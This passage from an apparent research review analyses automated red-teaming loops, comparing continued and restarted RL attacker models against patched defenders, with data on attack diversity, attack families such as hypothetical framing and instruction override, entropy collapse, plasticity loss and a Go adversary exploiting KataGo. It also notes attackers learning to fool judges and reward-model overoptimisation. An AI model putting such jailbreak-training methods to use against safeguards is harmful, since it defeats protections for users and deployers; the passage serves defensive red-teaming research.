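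Developers could also supply the missing prompts without resetting the attacker. If the base model wrote a quarter of each batch, about ten of the 128 prompts would come from B or C. This requires a training method that can learn from another model's prompts, as GFlowNet training can. Yun and colleagues' replay buffer is another source, since the attacker would have written many prompts from B and C early in round one. Rescoring the buffer against the patched defender would show that those prompts still work and the ones from A don't. Yun and colleagues empty the buffer after each patch, so they don't test this.

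### Three attackers over twelve rounds

The arithmetic shows that a patched defender can push a continued attacker to new attacks. Whether it does in practice depends on the patches, the penalty and the amount of training. Tava's two studies are the most direct test so far, because they follow attackers that keep their weights while the defender changes, with the reference fixed at the base model.

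The first study asked whether the attackers became less varied. After every update, each attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours that it hadn't trained on. Tava turned the attacks into embeddings and calculated what he calls attack diversity retention (ADR):

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the attacks on behaviour $b$ after update $u$, and $d_b(0)$ is the same distance for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacks on each behaviour are as spread out as they were at the start. Before the experiment, Tava decided to count diversity as reduced only if the whole confidence interval was below 0.75.

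| Run | ADR after round 4 | ADR after round 8 | ADR after round 12 | First attacks that succeeded, before training and after round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% and 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% and 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% and 77% |

All three attackers ended up less varied and much more successful. The success rates are against the original defender, so that a change in the defender can't hide a change in the attacker. Diversity fell unevenly. In run 1, it rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above its starting value for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Run 1 also recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 late in training before falling again. Developers who checked only the first few rounds might have concluded that training was making the attacker more creative.

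Some of the decline comes from attacks getting longer. In two of the runs, the average attack roughly doubled in length, and the embeddings of longer attacks tend to be closer together. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final values rose to between 0.68 and 0.72. This comparison is rough because most of the later attacks fell into the longest of the three length bands.

The family labels give a different view. The table below shows how the successful attacks, pooled over the three runs, divided among the four most common of the seven families.

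| Family | Untrained attacker | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 0% | 14% | 63% |
| Format transformation | 65% | 53% | 16% |
| Instruction override | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| Contextual manipulation | 0% | 10% | 11% |

The attackers began with format transformation. After the defenders trained to refuse it, the attackers moved to hypothetical framing, as expected if patching a defender pushes the attacker to new attacks. (The first column is based on only 20 successes.) But the attackers kept using hypothetical framing after the defenders trained on that too. By the last update, it accounted for 79% of the successes in run 1 and 63% in run 2. Run 3 was more balanced, with 32% from hypothetical framing and 30% from contextual manipulation.

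Attacks can also narrow within a family. In one run, the mix of families became more even between the first and last updates, but the average distance between attacks from the same family on the same behaviour fell from 0.208 to 0.130. An attacker that uses several families may still be writing the same few attacks in each one. Counting families would not reveal this, and the average distance may not reveal the loss of a rare family.

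The study has several weaknesses. Tava stopped training after seeing that diversity was below the threshold in all three runs, which makes the final confidence intervals look better than they should. One classifier judged every attack, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Most importantly for this question, every run had a changing defender, so the study can't show whether the patches slowed the narrowing, sped it up or had no effect.

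### A patched defender against a frozen one

Tava's second study adds the missing comparison with three runs of 24 attacker updates, all using the same random seed and the same behaviours. In the first, the defender trains after every second attacker update, as before. In the second, the defender never changes. In the third, the defender changes but the attacker's learning rate is halved.

| Measure | Patched defender | Frozen defender | Patched defender, half learning rate |
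|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success against original defender after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success against original defender after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Halfway through, the attacker facing the frozen defender had lost half its diversity, while the one facing the patched defender had lost only a tenth. By the end, their losses were almost equal. Patching delayed the loss of diversity by about six updates but did not prevent it.

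The patches seem to have done more than slow the attacker down. Tava also compared the two attackers when they were about equally successful against the original defender. When 50–60% of attacks worked, diversity averaged 0.87 with the patched defender and 0.64 with the frozen one. Once success reached 70%, the values were 0.55 and 0.51. So the patched defender seems to have let the attacker become fairly successful without narrowing its attacks, but the attacker still narrowed them by the time it was highly successful. Each attacker had only a few checkpoints in the 50–60% range, so this comparison is tentative.

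Training against the patched defender may also have made the attacker stronger. After 24 updates, that attacker succeeded more often against the original defender than an attacker trained only against the original. With only one run of each kind, this could be chance, but it fits the idea that an attacker learns more from a changing opponent than from a fixed one.

The delay would also explain why a shorter experiment might produce more optimistic results. Self-RedTeam's attacker used a wider range of tactics when its defender kept learning, but a comparison at a single point in training can't show whether that difference would have lasted.

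It is less clear how much to trust the six-update delay. The runs with patched and frozen defenders had identical settings until the first patch, which came after the second attacker update, but their ADR values already differed by 0.16 by then. Three more runs with patched defenders, from the first study, had ADR values of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. The 0.891 in the table is therefore the highest of the four, and their average is 0.76. The frozen run is still well below all four, so there probably was a real difference at that point.

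The timing is less clear. The three earlier runs first dropped below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, hardly later than the frozen run, but they hovered around that threshold for several more updates while the frozen run kept falling. The six-update delay comes from only one pair of runs, so "slower narrowing" is a safer description than any particular number.

### Why the patches didn't redirect the attacker

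The records from these runs also suggest why the attacker did not move to new attacks. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same behaviour from the previous batch. If the earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed. An effective patch should shrink this advantage, because the defender has just learned to refuse the attacks that used to work. But the advantage was 14 points right after a patch and 13 points otherwise. A patch may still have reduced it slightly, but in the main patched run the uncertainty range excludes a fall of more than about 3 points.

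The defender learned something from its training, as from round 8 on it favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did in every check on the last 20 training pairs. But 57–65% of the attacker's prompts still worked on it in the last four updates, while the other attacker succeeded 51–67% of the time against the frozen defender. Hypothetical framing rose from 16% of the successful attacks in the defender's training data in round 1 to 56% in round 6, and it remained the family the attacker used most. The defender apparently learned to refuse the examples it was trained on, but not hypothetical framing in general.

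By the end of training, more than 80% of the attacker's prompts began with the same four words, up from 7–16% in the middle of training. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for all other attacks. The attacker had therefore almost stopped using alternatives that succeeded only ten percentage points less often.

Tava gives the drift penalty a weight of 0.005, a twentieth of the value in Active Attacks. By the formula for the best attacker, a five-point advantage in success then multiplies an attack's share by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The formula applies only roughly because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, but the rescaling weakens the penalty further. The optimum in Tava's loop is therefore a very narrow attacker, whatever the defender does. Patches can change which attacks it settles on, but as long as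 one attack works slightly better than the rest, the objective doesn't reward using the others.

Tava reaches a similar conclusion from the records. In the first study, the successful attacks were more alike than the valid attacks as a whole at all 72 updates, including the first. The reward counts only successes, so training favours a set of attacks that is already narrower than what the attacker wrote. He suggests that changing the defender or the learning rate will change when the narrowing happens, but that preventing it would require changing the reward, for example by adding a bonus for attacks that differ from one another. The evidence for this is indirect, since he didn't try a different reward or measure whether each update made the successful attacks more likely. The attacker may also succeed more often with its favourite opening because it has practised it more.

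A restarted attacker with the same reward and penalty would move toward the same narrow optimum, but would have the advantage of trying a variety of attacks along the way. Neither study includes a restarted attacker, so the size of that advantage in Tava's loop is unknown.

Stronger patches might also have given a different result, as Tava notes. Each of his defender updates takes about 12 optimiser steps on at most 96 pairs. In Active Attacks, each patch takes 200 steps with 1,024 examples per step, or more than 2,000 times as many examples (most of them repeats). The training methods and models differ too, but a patch of that size is more likely than Tava's to resemble the one in the worked example, where A's success fell from 90% to 5%. His studies show that light patches don't keep a continued attacker varied, but not whether heavy ones would.

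### Evidence from Go

The board game Go is an example with much heavier patches. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo plays far better than any human, but earlier researchers had found an adversary that beat it in 97% of games and that amateurs can beat. This adversary uses the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the ring. The attack works because KataGo misjudges how safe such groups are.

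Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the defender continued training from its previous version, playing 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. A new adversary then started from the previous one's weights and trained against the updated defender.

Each defender learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. The next adversary then generally found a way to win again. Three of the nine adversaries, from rounds 5, 6 and 8, did poorly against their own defenders. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries got stuck, not that the defenders were stronger, because the round-9 adversary could beat all the defenders, including the ones from those three rounds. It had continued from the round-8 adversary and trained for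 longer than the others. So a continued attacker that stops making progress may still be able to improve.

The nine adversaries' attacks were less varied than their success suggests, since all of them were cyclic attacks. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but they mattered a great deal for the defenders, because learning to handle one version did not teach them to handle the next. Heavy patching pushed the continued adversary to new versions of the cyclic attack, but not to a different kind of attack.

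Tseng and colleagues then tested the final defender against adversaries that had not been through the nine rounds. They also trained adversaries against the December 2023 version of KataGo, whose developer had spent a year adding cyclic positions to its training. The table compares the adversaries by where they started. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and it plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

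| Defender | Starting point of the adversary | Adversary's win rate | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| After nine rounds | Previous round's adversary | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | Cyclic |
| After nine rounds | Early checkpoint from before the cyclic attack | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | Cyclic |
| After nine rounds | Original cyclic adversary | 91% at 512 visits | Cyclic |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adversary trained against the May 2023 version | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | Cyclic |
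| KataGo, December 2023 | Early checkpoint from before the cyclic attack | 91% at 512 visits | New, not cyclic |

The early checkpoint is the closest equivalent to a restarted attacker with a short warm-up. It could beat the original KataGo only when KataGo used almost no search, and it had not yet learned the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues started some adversaries from it to encourage exploration.

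New adversaries could beat a defender that had been through nine rounds of hardening, so surviving the continued adversary's earlier attacks did not make the defender safe. But the new adversaries were much weaker when the defender searched more deeply. The win rate of the one trained from the early checkpoint fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The one trained from the original cyclic adversary also failed at high visits, while the continued adversary still won most of its games at 4,096. The comparison isn't a fair test of the starting weights, because the continued adversary had three to five times as much total training as the other two. Training for both new adversaries had levelled off, though, so more training might not have closed the gap.

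Restarting the attacker from an early checkpoint produced a new kind of attack against one defender but not the other. Against the December 2023 version, the restarted adversary found an attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally take the position back. The adversary that continued from an existing cyclic attack found another cyclic attack. Against the defender patched over nine rounds, an adversary started from the same early checkpoint learned a cyclic attack again, presumably because ring-shaped groups were still the easiest weakness to find.

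In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks on the December 2023 version to its training. Tseng and colleagues then continued training the May 2023 adversary again, against the May 2024 version. The adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, with a larger ring.

The cyclic attack resembles hypothetical framing in Tava's runs. In both cases, the developers patched particular examples, and the attacker kept using the same family of attacks because the family as a whole still worked. Go is a very different setting, however. The rules decide who won, so there is no judge to mislead, and no penalty ties the adversary to a reference model. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries also choose their moves by searching ahead with access to the defender's network, so they can find good moves that their own weights rate as unlikely. A language model that samples its prompts directly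 lacks this search, so it might depend more on its starting weights than the Go adversaries did.

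## Whether a continued attacker loses the ability to learn

A continued attacker that stops finding new attacks may have lost plasticity, so that its network would learn little even from examples of a new attack that works. Or it may have narrowed, so that it could learn the attack from examples but never generates one for training to reward. The success rate stops rising in both cases, so it doesn't show which problem the attacker has. Examples of new attacks should help a narrowed attacker, but one that has lost plasticity probably needs some of its weights reset.

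### A test that separates the two

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity directly. They trained GPT-style models on eight languages in turn and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. At intervals they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which the main training never included, recorded how fast its loss fell, and discarded the copy. If later copies learn Vietnamese more slowly than earlier ones, the model has lost plasticity.

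Developers could test an attacker in the same way. They would choose an attack family that the attacker doesn't use and collect successful examples of it, for instance from human testers. They would then fine-tune copies of the long-trained attacker and the base model on those prompts, with identical settings, and compare the learning curves on other prompts from the family. The attacker's habits can't interfere, because it doesn't have to find the prompts itself. A second run, with reinforcement learning and no examples, would show whether it can find such prompts on its own.

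| Learning from examples | Finding the family without examples | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the base model | Succeeds | Neither |
| As fast as the base model | Fails | Narrowing |
| Slower than the base model | Fails | Loss of plasticity, perhaps with narrowing |

A narrowed attacker gives unfamiliar prompts a very low probability, so its loss on them starts higher. It could take longer to reach a given loss even if it learns just as well. It is fairer to compare how many steps each copy needs to get from one fixed loss to a lower one.

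### Experiments on smaller networks

The worry about continued training comes from experiments on much smaller networks. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared this warm-started network with one trained on all the images from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on new images. With the Adam optimiser, its accuracy was 74.4% instead of 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and 35.0% instead of 41.4% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a set of house numbers, the gap was only 0.1 points. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but then training took about as long as starting again.

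The network could still fit the new data, but it generalised worse. An attacker with this problem would learn the new prompts it was shown but struggle to write variations that work.

Ash and Adams' remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every weight by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before the next round of training. In an experiment that added 1,000 images at a time, training with $\lambda = 0.6$ was much faster than training from a random start and reached the same accuracy. They also found that a warm start often helps when the second dataset is small. A red-team round supplies few examples compared with the base model's training data, so it may be closer to that case.

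In reinforcement learning, the model's own behaviour determines what data it gets, so early mistakes can compound. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After it had collected 100 data points, they updated it 100,000 times on only those points, then returned to normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million more steps of experience. They call this tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias.

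In another experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a fresh agent, which learned quickly, so the data was good enough and the first agent couldn't learn from it. Developers could test a stalled attacker the same way, by training the base model on the attacker's prompts and their scores. If the base model becomes a better attacker, the stalled attacker's main problem isn't a lack of useful prompts.

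Nikishin and colleagues then reset part or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. This improved all three algorithms they tried. The scores in the table are averages that exclude the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | Simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
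| DrQ | Simulated robots, from camera images | 569 | 762 |

The benefit grew with the number of updates per step, and at 32 updates it more than doubled SAC's performance. Tava's attacker has no replay buffer and uses each batch for only one update, so it should be less prone to the primacy bias than an attacker that keeps relearning old prompts. Emptying the buffer seriously hurt performance in these experiments, but the tasks didn't change, so the old rewards were still correct. Many of an attacker's old rewards are no longer correct after a patch.

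Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, ran much longer sequences of tasks. In one, a network learned to tell two kinds of image apart, then two others, and so on. It reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear model, or worse. In another, a network learned 100 classes, five at a time. At first, keeping its weights worked better than retraining from scratch. After 40 classes it worked worse, and by the end accuracy was 5% lower.

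Dohare and colleagues' closest parallel to a changing defender is a simulated ant that has to walk while the friction of the floor changes every two million steps. Trained with PPO, the ant did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. The changes weren't the only cause, because with constant friction the ant improved for about three million steps and then its performance collapsed. They add that plasticity loss "may not occur at all for small numbers of tasks", and most red-team loops run for a few dozen rounds at most.

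### Dead units, growing weights and old optimiser state

A unit is dead or dormant if it is almost always inactive. Such a unit contributes little to the output and gets little training signal, so the network has less capacity for new tasks. In Dohare and colleagues' ant experiment, most units became dormant. The weights also grew steadily, which can make a network harder to change, because a step of the same size changes a large weight by a smaller fraction. A penalty on large weights reduced the loss of plasticity in many of their experiments. So did a method they call continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitialising a few of the least-used units.

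Neither dormant units nor growing weights explain the loss of plasticity in all the language models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained. In a model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model kept losing plasticity after its share of dormant units had stopped rising, and the 106-million-parameter model got worse at learning Vietnamese while its weights shrank on average.

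The optimiser is a third possible cause. Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the gradients suddenly grow after a task changes, that average is out of date and the first steps can be too large. Tuning Adam reduced the ant's decline. But Nikishin and colleagues found that resetting the optimiser made almost no difference, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still saw plasticity loss when they reset it before every task. Tava's loop also starts every batch with a new optimiser state, so an old state can't explain any stall there.

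### Large models with small adapters

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found plasticity loss at every size they trained, from 5 to 314 million parameters, but larger models lost it later. They fitted the number of tasks $T$ before the loss appears to the number of parameters $P$, not counting embeddings:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Each task is five billion tokens of text. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with Springer and colleagues' earlier finding that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens of pretraining. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the size of Tava's attacker, the formula gives about 16 trillion tokens. Tava's attackers wrote about 37,000 training attacks each. Even at 1,000 tokens per attack, that is 37 million tokens, less than 1/400,000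 of the 16 trillion.

This comparison is only a rough guide. The formula comes from pretraining, where every weight changes, and a 14-billion-parameter model is about 45 times the size of the largest model used to fit it. Reinforcement learning may also reduce plasticity faster per token. But an adapter leaves the base model's weights frozen, so only the adapter's own weights can grow.

Restarting a language model also differs from the resets in the small-network experiments, which replaced trained weights with random ones that had all their plasticity. A restarted attacker goes back to a model already pretrained on trillions of tokens. If pretraining has made that model harder to train, restarting won't help, because the continued and restarted attackers both have this problem.

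None of the red-teaming papers discussed so far tests its attacker's plasticity, so they don't show how much a LoRA attacker loses. Indirect evidence suggests the loss isn't severe over a few dozen updates. Tava's attackers were still becoming more successful late in training. In the Go experiments, which trained whole networks, the adversary that had stalled for several rounds recovered with longer training. MAGIC's attacker did get much worse, but low plasticity alone wouldn't explain that, because it should stop an attacker from improving rather than remove skill it already has.

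### Entropy collapse

Narrowing has a better-understood cause in language models. The entropy of a model's output is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of output $a$. It is high if the model spreads its probability over many outputs and zero if it always gives the same one. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a large fall in entropy during training, to the point where a few tokens have most of the probability. For a small update, *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the change. With $\eta$ for the size of the step, it is

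$$\Delta H \approx -\eta \, \mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

Here $A(a)$ is the output's advantage over the average score. If common outputs score best, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Entropy rises if rare outputs score best.

Suppose an attacker uses family A for 90% of its prompts and family B for 10%. A works 60% of the time and B 50%. The average is 59%, so A's advantage is 0.01 and B's is −0.09. The covariance is about +0.02, so the attacker's prompts become less varied. Now suppose a patch cuts A's success to 5%. A's advantage becomes −0.045 and B's +0.405. The covariance is about −0.09, so the prompts become more varied. An effective patch can therefore reverse entropy collapse, but the collapse continues if a weaker patch leaves A more successful than B.

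The reversal still depends on the attacker writing some prompts from B. If only 1% of its prompts came from B, 85% of groups of sixteen attacks would contain none.

Developers have several ways to slow the collapse, but none fully prevents it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports Cui and colleagues' finding that an entropy bonus of fixed weight isn't enough. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* found that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more random, only delayed the collapse. NVIDIA also raised GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can increase per update, from the usual 20% to 40%. This mostly helps rare tokens, because a 20% increase in a tiny probability is still tiny.

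Another method, Clip-Cov, restricts updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on reinforcement learning, reports that Clip-Cov slowed collapse but did not always prevent it. In runs that did not collapse, entropy stayed up but accuracy rose and fell. An attacker with high entropy may therefore still not be learning much, so developers need to track its success as well.

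The formula can also fail in practice. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a case where the theory predicted constant entropy but entropy changed in the experiments, and links the difference to the limit on how far each update can move a token's probability.

### Resetting the reference in a long run

The penalty for drifting from the reference model can also stall a long run. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA reset the reference to a recent copy of the model partly because the penalty had come to dominate the loss and the updates had shrunk. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in eight stages, several of which included such a reset, and ended 14.7 points higher on mathematics and 13.9 points higher on coding than it started.

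The model kept its trained weights throughout, so a long-trained language model can start improving again without a restart. It isn't clear how much the resets contributed, because the developers also changed the training data, the rewards and the number of samples during training.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues theoretically for moving the reference model during training. A penalty for moving away from the base model has to be weak for the model to improve much, but a weak penalty doesn't stop the model from losing some of the good answers it could once produce. If developers keep moving the reference to the latest model, they can use a strong penalty at each stage and the model can still reach the best possible score. In theory, the model also keeps its range of good answers, provided that each stage gets close enough to its optimum.

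The theory assumes that the task stays the same, so the earlier objection to a moving reference doesn't apply. Four stages, each with a penalty weight of 0.4, have the same optimum as one stage with a weight of 0.1, according to the formula for the best attacker. The smaller steps presumably make it easier to reach that optimum without losing good answers. In red-teaming, developers could move the reference during a round and reset it to the base model when they change the defender.

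The theory also guarantees only that the best answers are preserved. This is not enough for a red team, because developers want to know about an attack that works half the time even if another works more often.

### Three starting points, compared directly

The closest experiment to choosing between continuing and restarting an attacker comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, which predicts what people prefer. The language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers collect preferences on the language model's latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the language model again. The reward model is much like a defender that developers keep patching.

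Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter model and tried three starting points for each round: the original fine-tuned model, the last round's model, or a mixture of the last round's starting and final weights. A much larger reward model, which the language model never trained on, stood in for people's real preferences.

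Restarting was the most robust approach. The continued model overfitted again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average score from the larger model stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which would mean the model had narrowed rather than lost plasticity, but they didn't run a test that could distinguish the two. The mixture improved from round to round but didn't catch up with the restarted model, and it couldn't rescue the runs that had overfitted most.

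This is real evidence for restarting, but the starting weights weren't the only difference. The mixture's KL penalty was measured against its own starting point, and continuing is the extreme case of the same method. So the continued model could drift further from the original every round, while the penalty kept pulling the restarted one back towards it. A continued attacker with a fixed reference might have done better. The model was also small, and training changed the whole network instead of an adapter.

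### Keeping part of the adapter

Developers don't have to choose between keeping the whole adapter and deleting it. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$. Multiplying that product by a factor $c$ gives

$$W = W_0 + c\,BA$$

The attacker continues at $c = 1$, restarts at $c = 0$, and keeps part of what it learned at values in between. Developers multiply only one of the adapter's two matrices by $c$, because multiplying both would scale the update by $c^2$. Lowering the adapter's built-in scaling constant would have the same immediate effect but would also weaken everything the attacker learns afterwards.

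The earlier three-family example gives a rough idea of how this would affect exploration. The attacker had put 99.2% of its prompts into family A, which the patch then blocked, while B and C still worked half the time. If the logarithm of each prompt's probability changes in proportion to $c$, the first batch of 128 prompts would look like this:

| Factor $c$ | Prompts from B or C | Successes from B or C |
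|---|---|---|
| 1 (continue) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 17.4 | 8.7 |
| 0 (restart) | 38.4 | 19.2 |

In the example, halving the adapter gives seven times as many useful prompts as continuing. But real networks don't respond so evenly, and the example ignores the attacker's general ability to write attacks. A smaller factor would weaken that ability too, possibly before it restores variety.

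Scaling the adapter is closely related to shrink and perturb. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) describes this method as a weighted sum of the trained weights and a fresh random initialisation. Adapter scaling replaces the random weights with the pretrained model, which preserves the model's knowledge of language. But it adds no randomness, which Dohare and colleagues argue is necessary for lasting plasticity.

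The mixture that Wolf and colleagues tested comes from WARP, a 2024 method by Ramé and colleagues. It sets each round's starting weights to

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k+1} = (1-c)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_k + c\,\theta^{\text{end}}_k$$

After one round, WARP's formula gives the same result as scaling the adapter by $c$. In later rounds they differ because WARP pulls the weights back towards the start of the latest round, while adapter scaling pulls them back towards the base model. With $c = 0.5$, WARP's formula permanently keeps half of every round's update. If developers instead halve the whole adapter after every round, only about 3% of the first round's update is left after five rounds. Adapter scaling therefore makes older behaviour fade, which is useful when the defender keeps changing, and limits the lasting damage from a bad round. Wolf and colleagues' disappointing results with the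 mixture therefore don't rule out adapter scaling.

Some evidence suggests that pulling weights part of the way back works in language-model training. The method in *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) makes a few quick updates and then moves the weights partly back towards where they were. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 45.44 on mathematics after 200 steps, compared with 40.64 for a version that used a KL penalty instead. In a more aggressive setting with seven quick updates, it reached 46.14, while the KL version collapsed after step 80. These resets happen many times within one run on a fixed task, so the results don't show what would happen after a patch.

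To choose $c$, developers could have the attacker write a batch of prompts at each of several values before each round, then test the prompts against the patched defender. The most useful value is probably the one that gives the most successes outside the families they have already patched. If every value gives almost no such successes, scaling alone won't solve the problem, and the attacker will need examples from another source.

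## What continuing and restarting cost in compute

A restarted attacker has to relearn how to attack through attempts that mostly fail. Each attempt takes compute to generate the prompt, the defender's answer and the judge's verdict, and training the two models takes more. The table shows how much compute each of these takes in one round of Tava's loop and how much a restart adds.

| Item | One round | What a restart adds |
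|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks | 3,072 attacks of up to 300 tokens | Every attack written while relearning |
| Defender's answers | 3,072 answers of up to 600 tokens | One answer per extra attack |
| Judging | 3,072 verdicts | One verdict per extra attack |
| Attacker training | Two updates of up to 64 optimiser steps | The updates spent relearning |
| Defender retraining | About 12 optimiser steps | Nothing |

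The first three items grow together, so the number of attacks is a reasonable measure of compute. The share of time each item takes depends on the length of the attacks. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, timed an attacker that fills in a fixed number of blank tokens instead of writing from left to right. Against Qwen2.5-7B, a 32-token attack took 1.27 seconds from start to finish. Writing it took 0.27 seconds, and most of the rest went to finding out whether it worked. At 96 tokens, writing took 1.63 of the 2.73 seconds.

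### Groups that teach nothing

Under GRPO, a group of attacks on the same behaviour teaches the attacker something only if some succeed and some fail. If each of sixteen attacks succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a useful group is

$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^{16} - p^{16}$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all sixteen fail and that all sixteen succeed.

| Success rate $p$ | Useful groups | Attacks per useful group |
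|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 4.2% | 50% | 32 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 40% | nearly 100% | 16 |

Larger groups don't fix the problem. With 64 attacks per group and a success rate of 0.1%, about 6% of groups would be useful, but each group would require four times as many attacks, so getting a useful one would still take about 1,000 attacks.

Tava's groups were useful less often than the formula predicts. At the early success rate of 4.2%, 39% of groups were useful instead of the predicted 50%, and at the late rate of 40%, 89% were useful instead of nearly 100%. Differences in difficulty between behaviours would explain both gaps. The curve $u(p)$ bends downwards, so a mixture of easy and hard behaviours always gives fewer useful groups than equally difficult behaviours with the same average success rate. If half the behaviours had a success rate of 8.4% and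 the other half never worked, the average would be 4.2%, but only 38% of groups would be useful. If one behaviour in nine never worked and the rest worked 45% of the time, the average would be 40% and 89% of groups would be useful.

By these figures, a useful group required 41 attacks early in training and 18 late. The difference is real but not prohibitive, and it may not have reduced the amount of training, because Tava trains on at most 512 attacks from each batch of 1,536, and a useful share of 39% already supplies about 600.

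The cold start becomes a serious problem when the base model almost never succeeds. Tava skips an update if fewer than 64 attacks (four groups) carry a signal, and stops a run after six skips in a row. Neither happened in his runs. But if a restarted attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time on every behaviour, it would skip about 93% of its updates. It would then have roughly a two-in-three chance of skipping the first six, which would end the run before it had learned anything.

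At such low rates, the judge's mistakes also matter more. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 0.5% of failed attacks. For an attacker that really succeeds 40% of the time, fewer than 1% of apparent successes are false, but for one that really succeeds 0.1% of the time, about five in six are. The second attacker would mostly learn to fool the judge. Limbach and colleagues had a person check the results and found that automated judges can overstate attack success by up to 213%.

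### How hard a hardened defender is for a fresh attacker

The evidence is mixed on where a restarted attacker would fall on this scale. In the DACE experiments, an untrained attacker still succeeded about 10% of the time against two hardened defenders. At that rate, roughly four in five groups would be useful if the behaviours were equally difficult.

Limbach and colleagues report less encouraging results. They allowed their attacker 512 attempts at each of 60 behaviours and counted only answers that the judge scored as clearly harmful. Before training, the attacker succeeded at least once on 58% of the behaviours against Llama-3-8B, on 32% against a version with a defence called Circuit Breakers, and on 13% once they added an external filter. So 512 attempts, the equivalent of 32 groups of sixteen, produced no success against Circuit Breakers on about two-thirds of the behaviours.

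Training nevertheless raised the 32% to 62% and the 13% to 35%. The attacker trained on all the behaviours together, so it could presumably learn from the ones that sometimes worked and then start succeeding on the rest. A restarted attacker can therefore recover from a very uneven start if it sometimes succeeds on a few goals. A developer who gives the new attacker only the goals the old one failed to achieve prevents it from learning this way.

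A more detailed reward also helps. Bullwinkel and colleagues score the attacker's prompt as well as the defender's answer, and normalise the two scores separately. The attacker can therefore still learn which prompts were more coherent and closer to the goal, even if every attack in a group draws the same flat refusal. One of their attackers, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B, was trained for only 200 steps. It began with no successes on the AdvBench test behaviours and reached a 79% success rate against GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was not hardened against this attacker, but the result shows that an attacker can improve from a starting success rate near zero.

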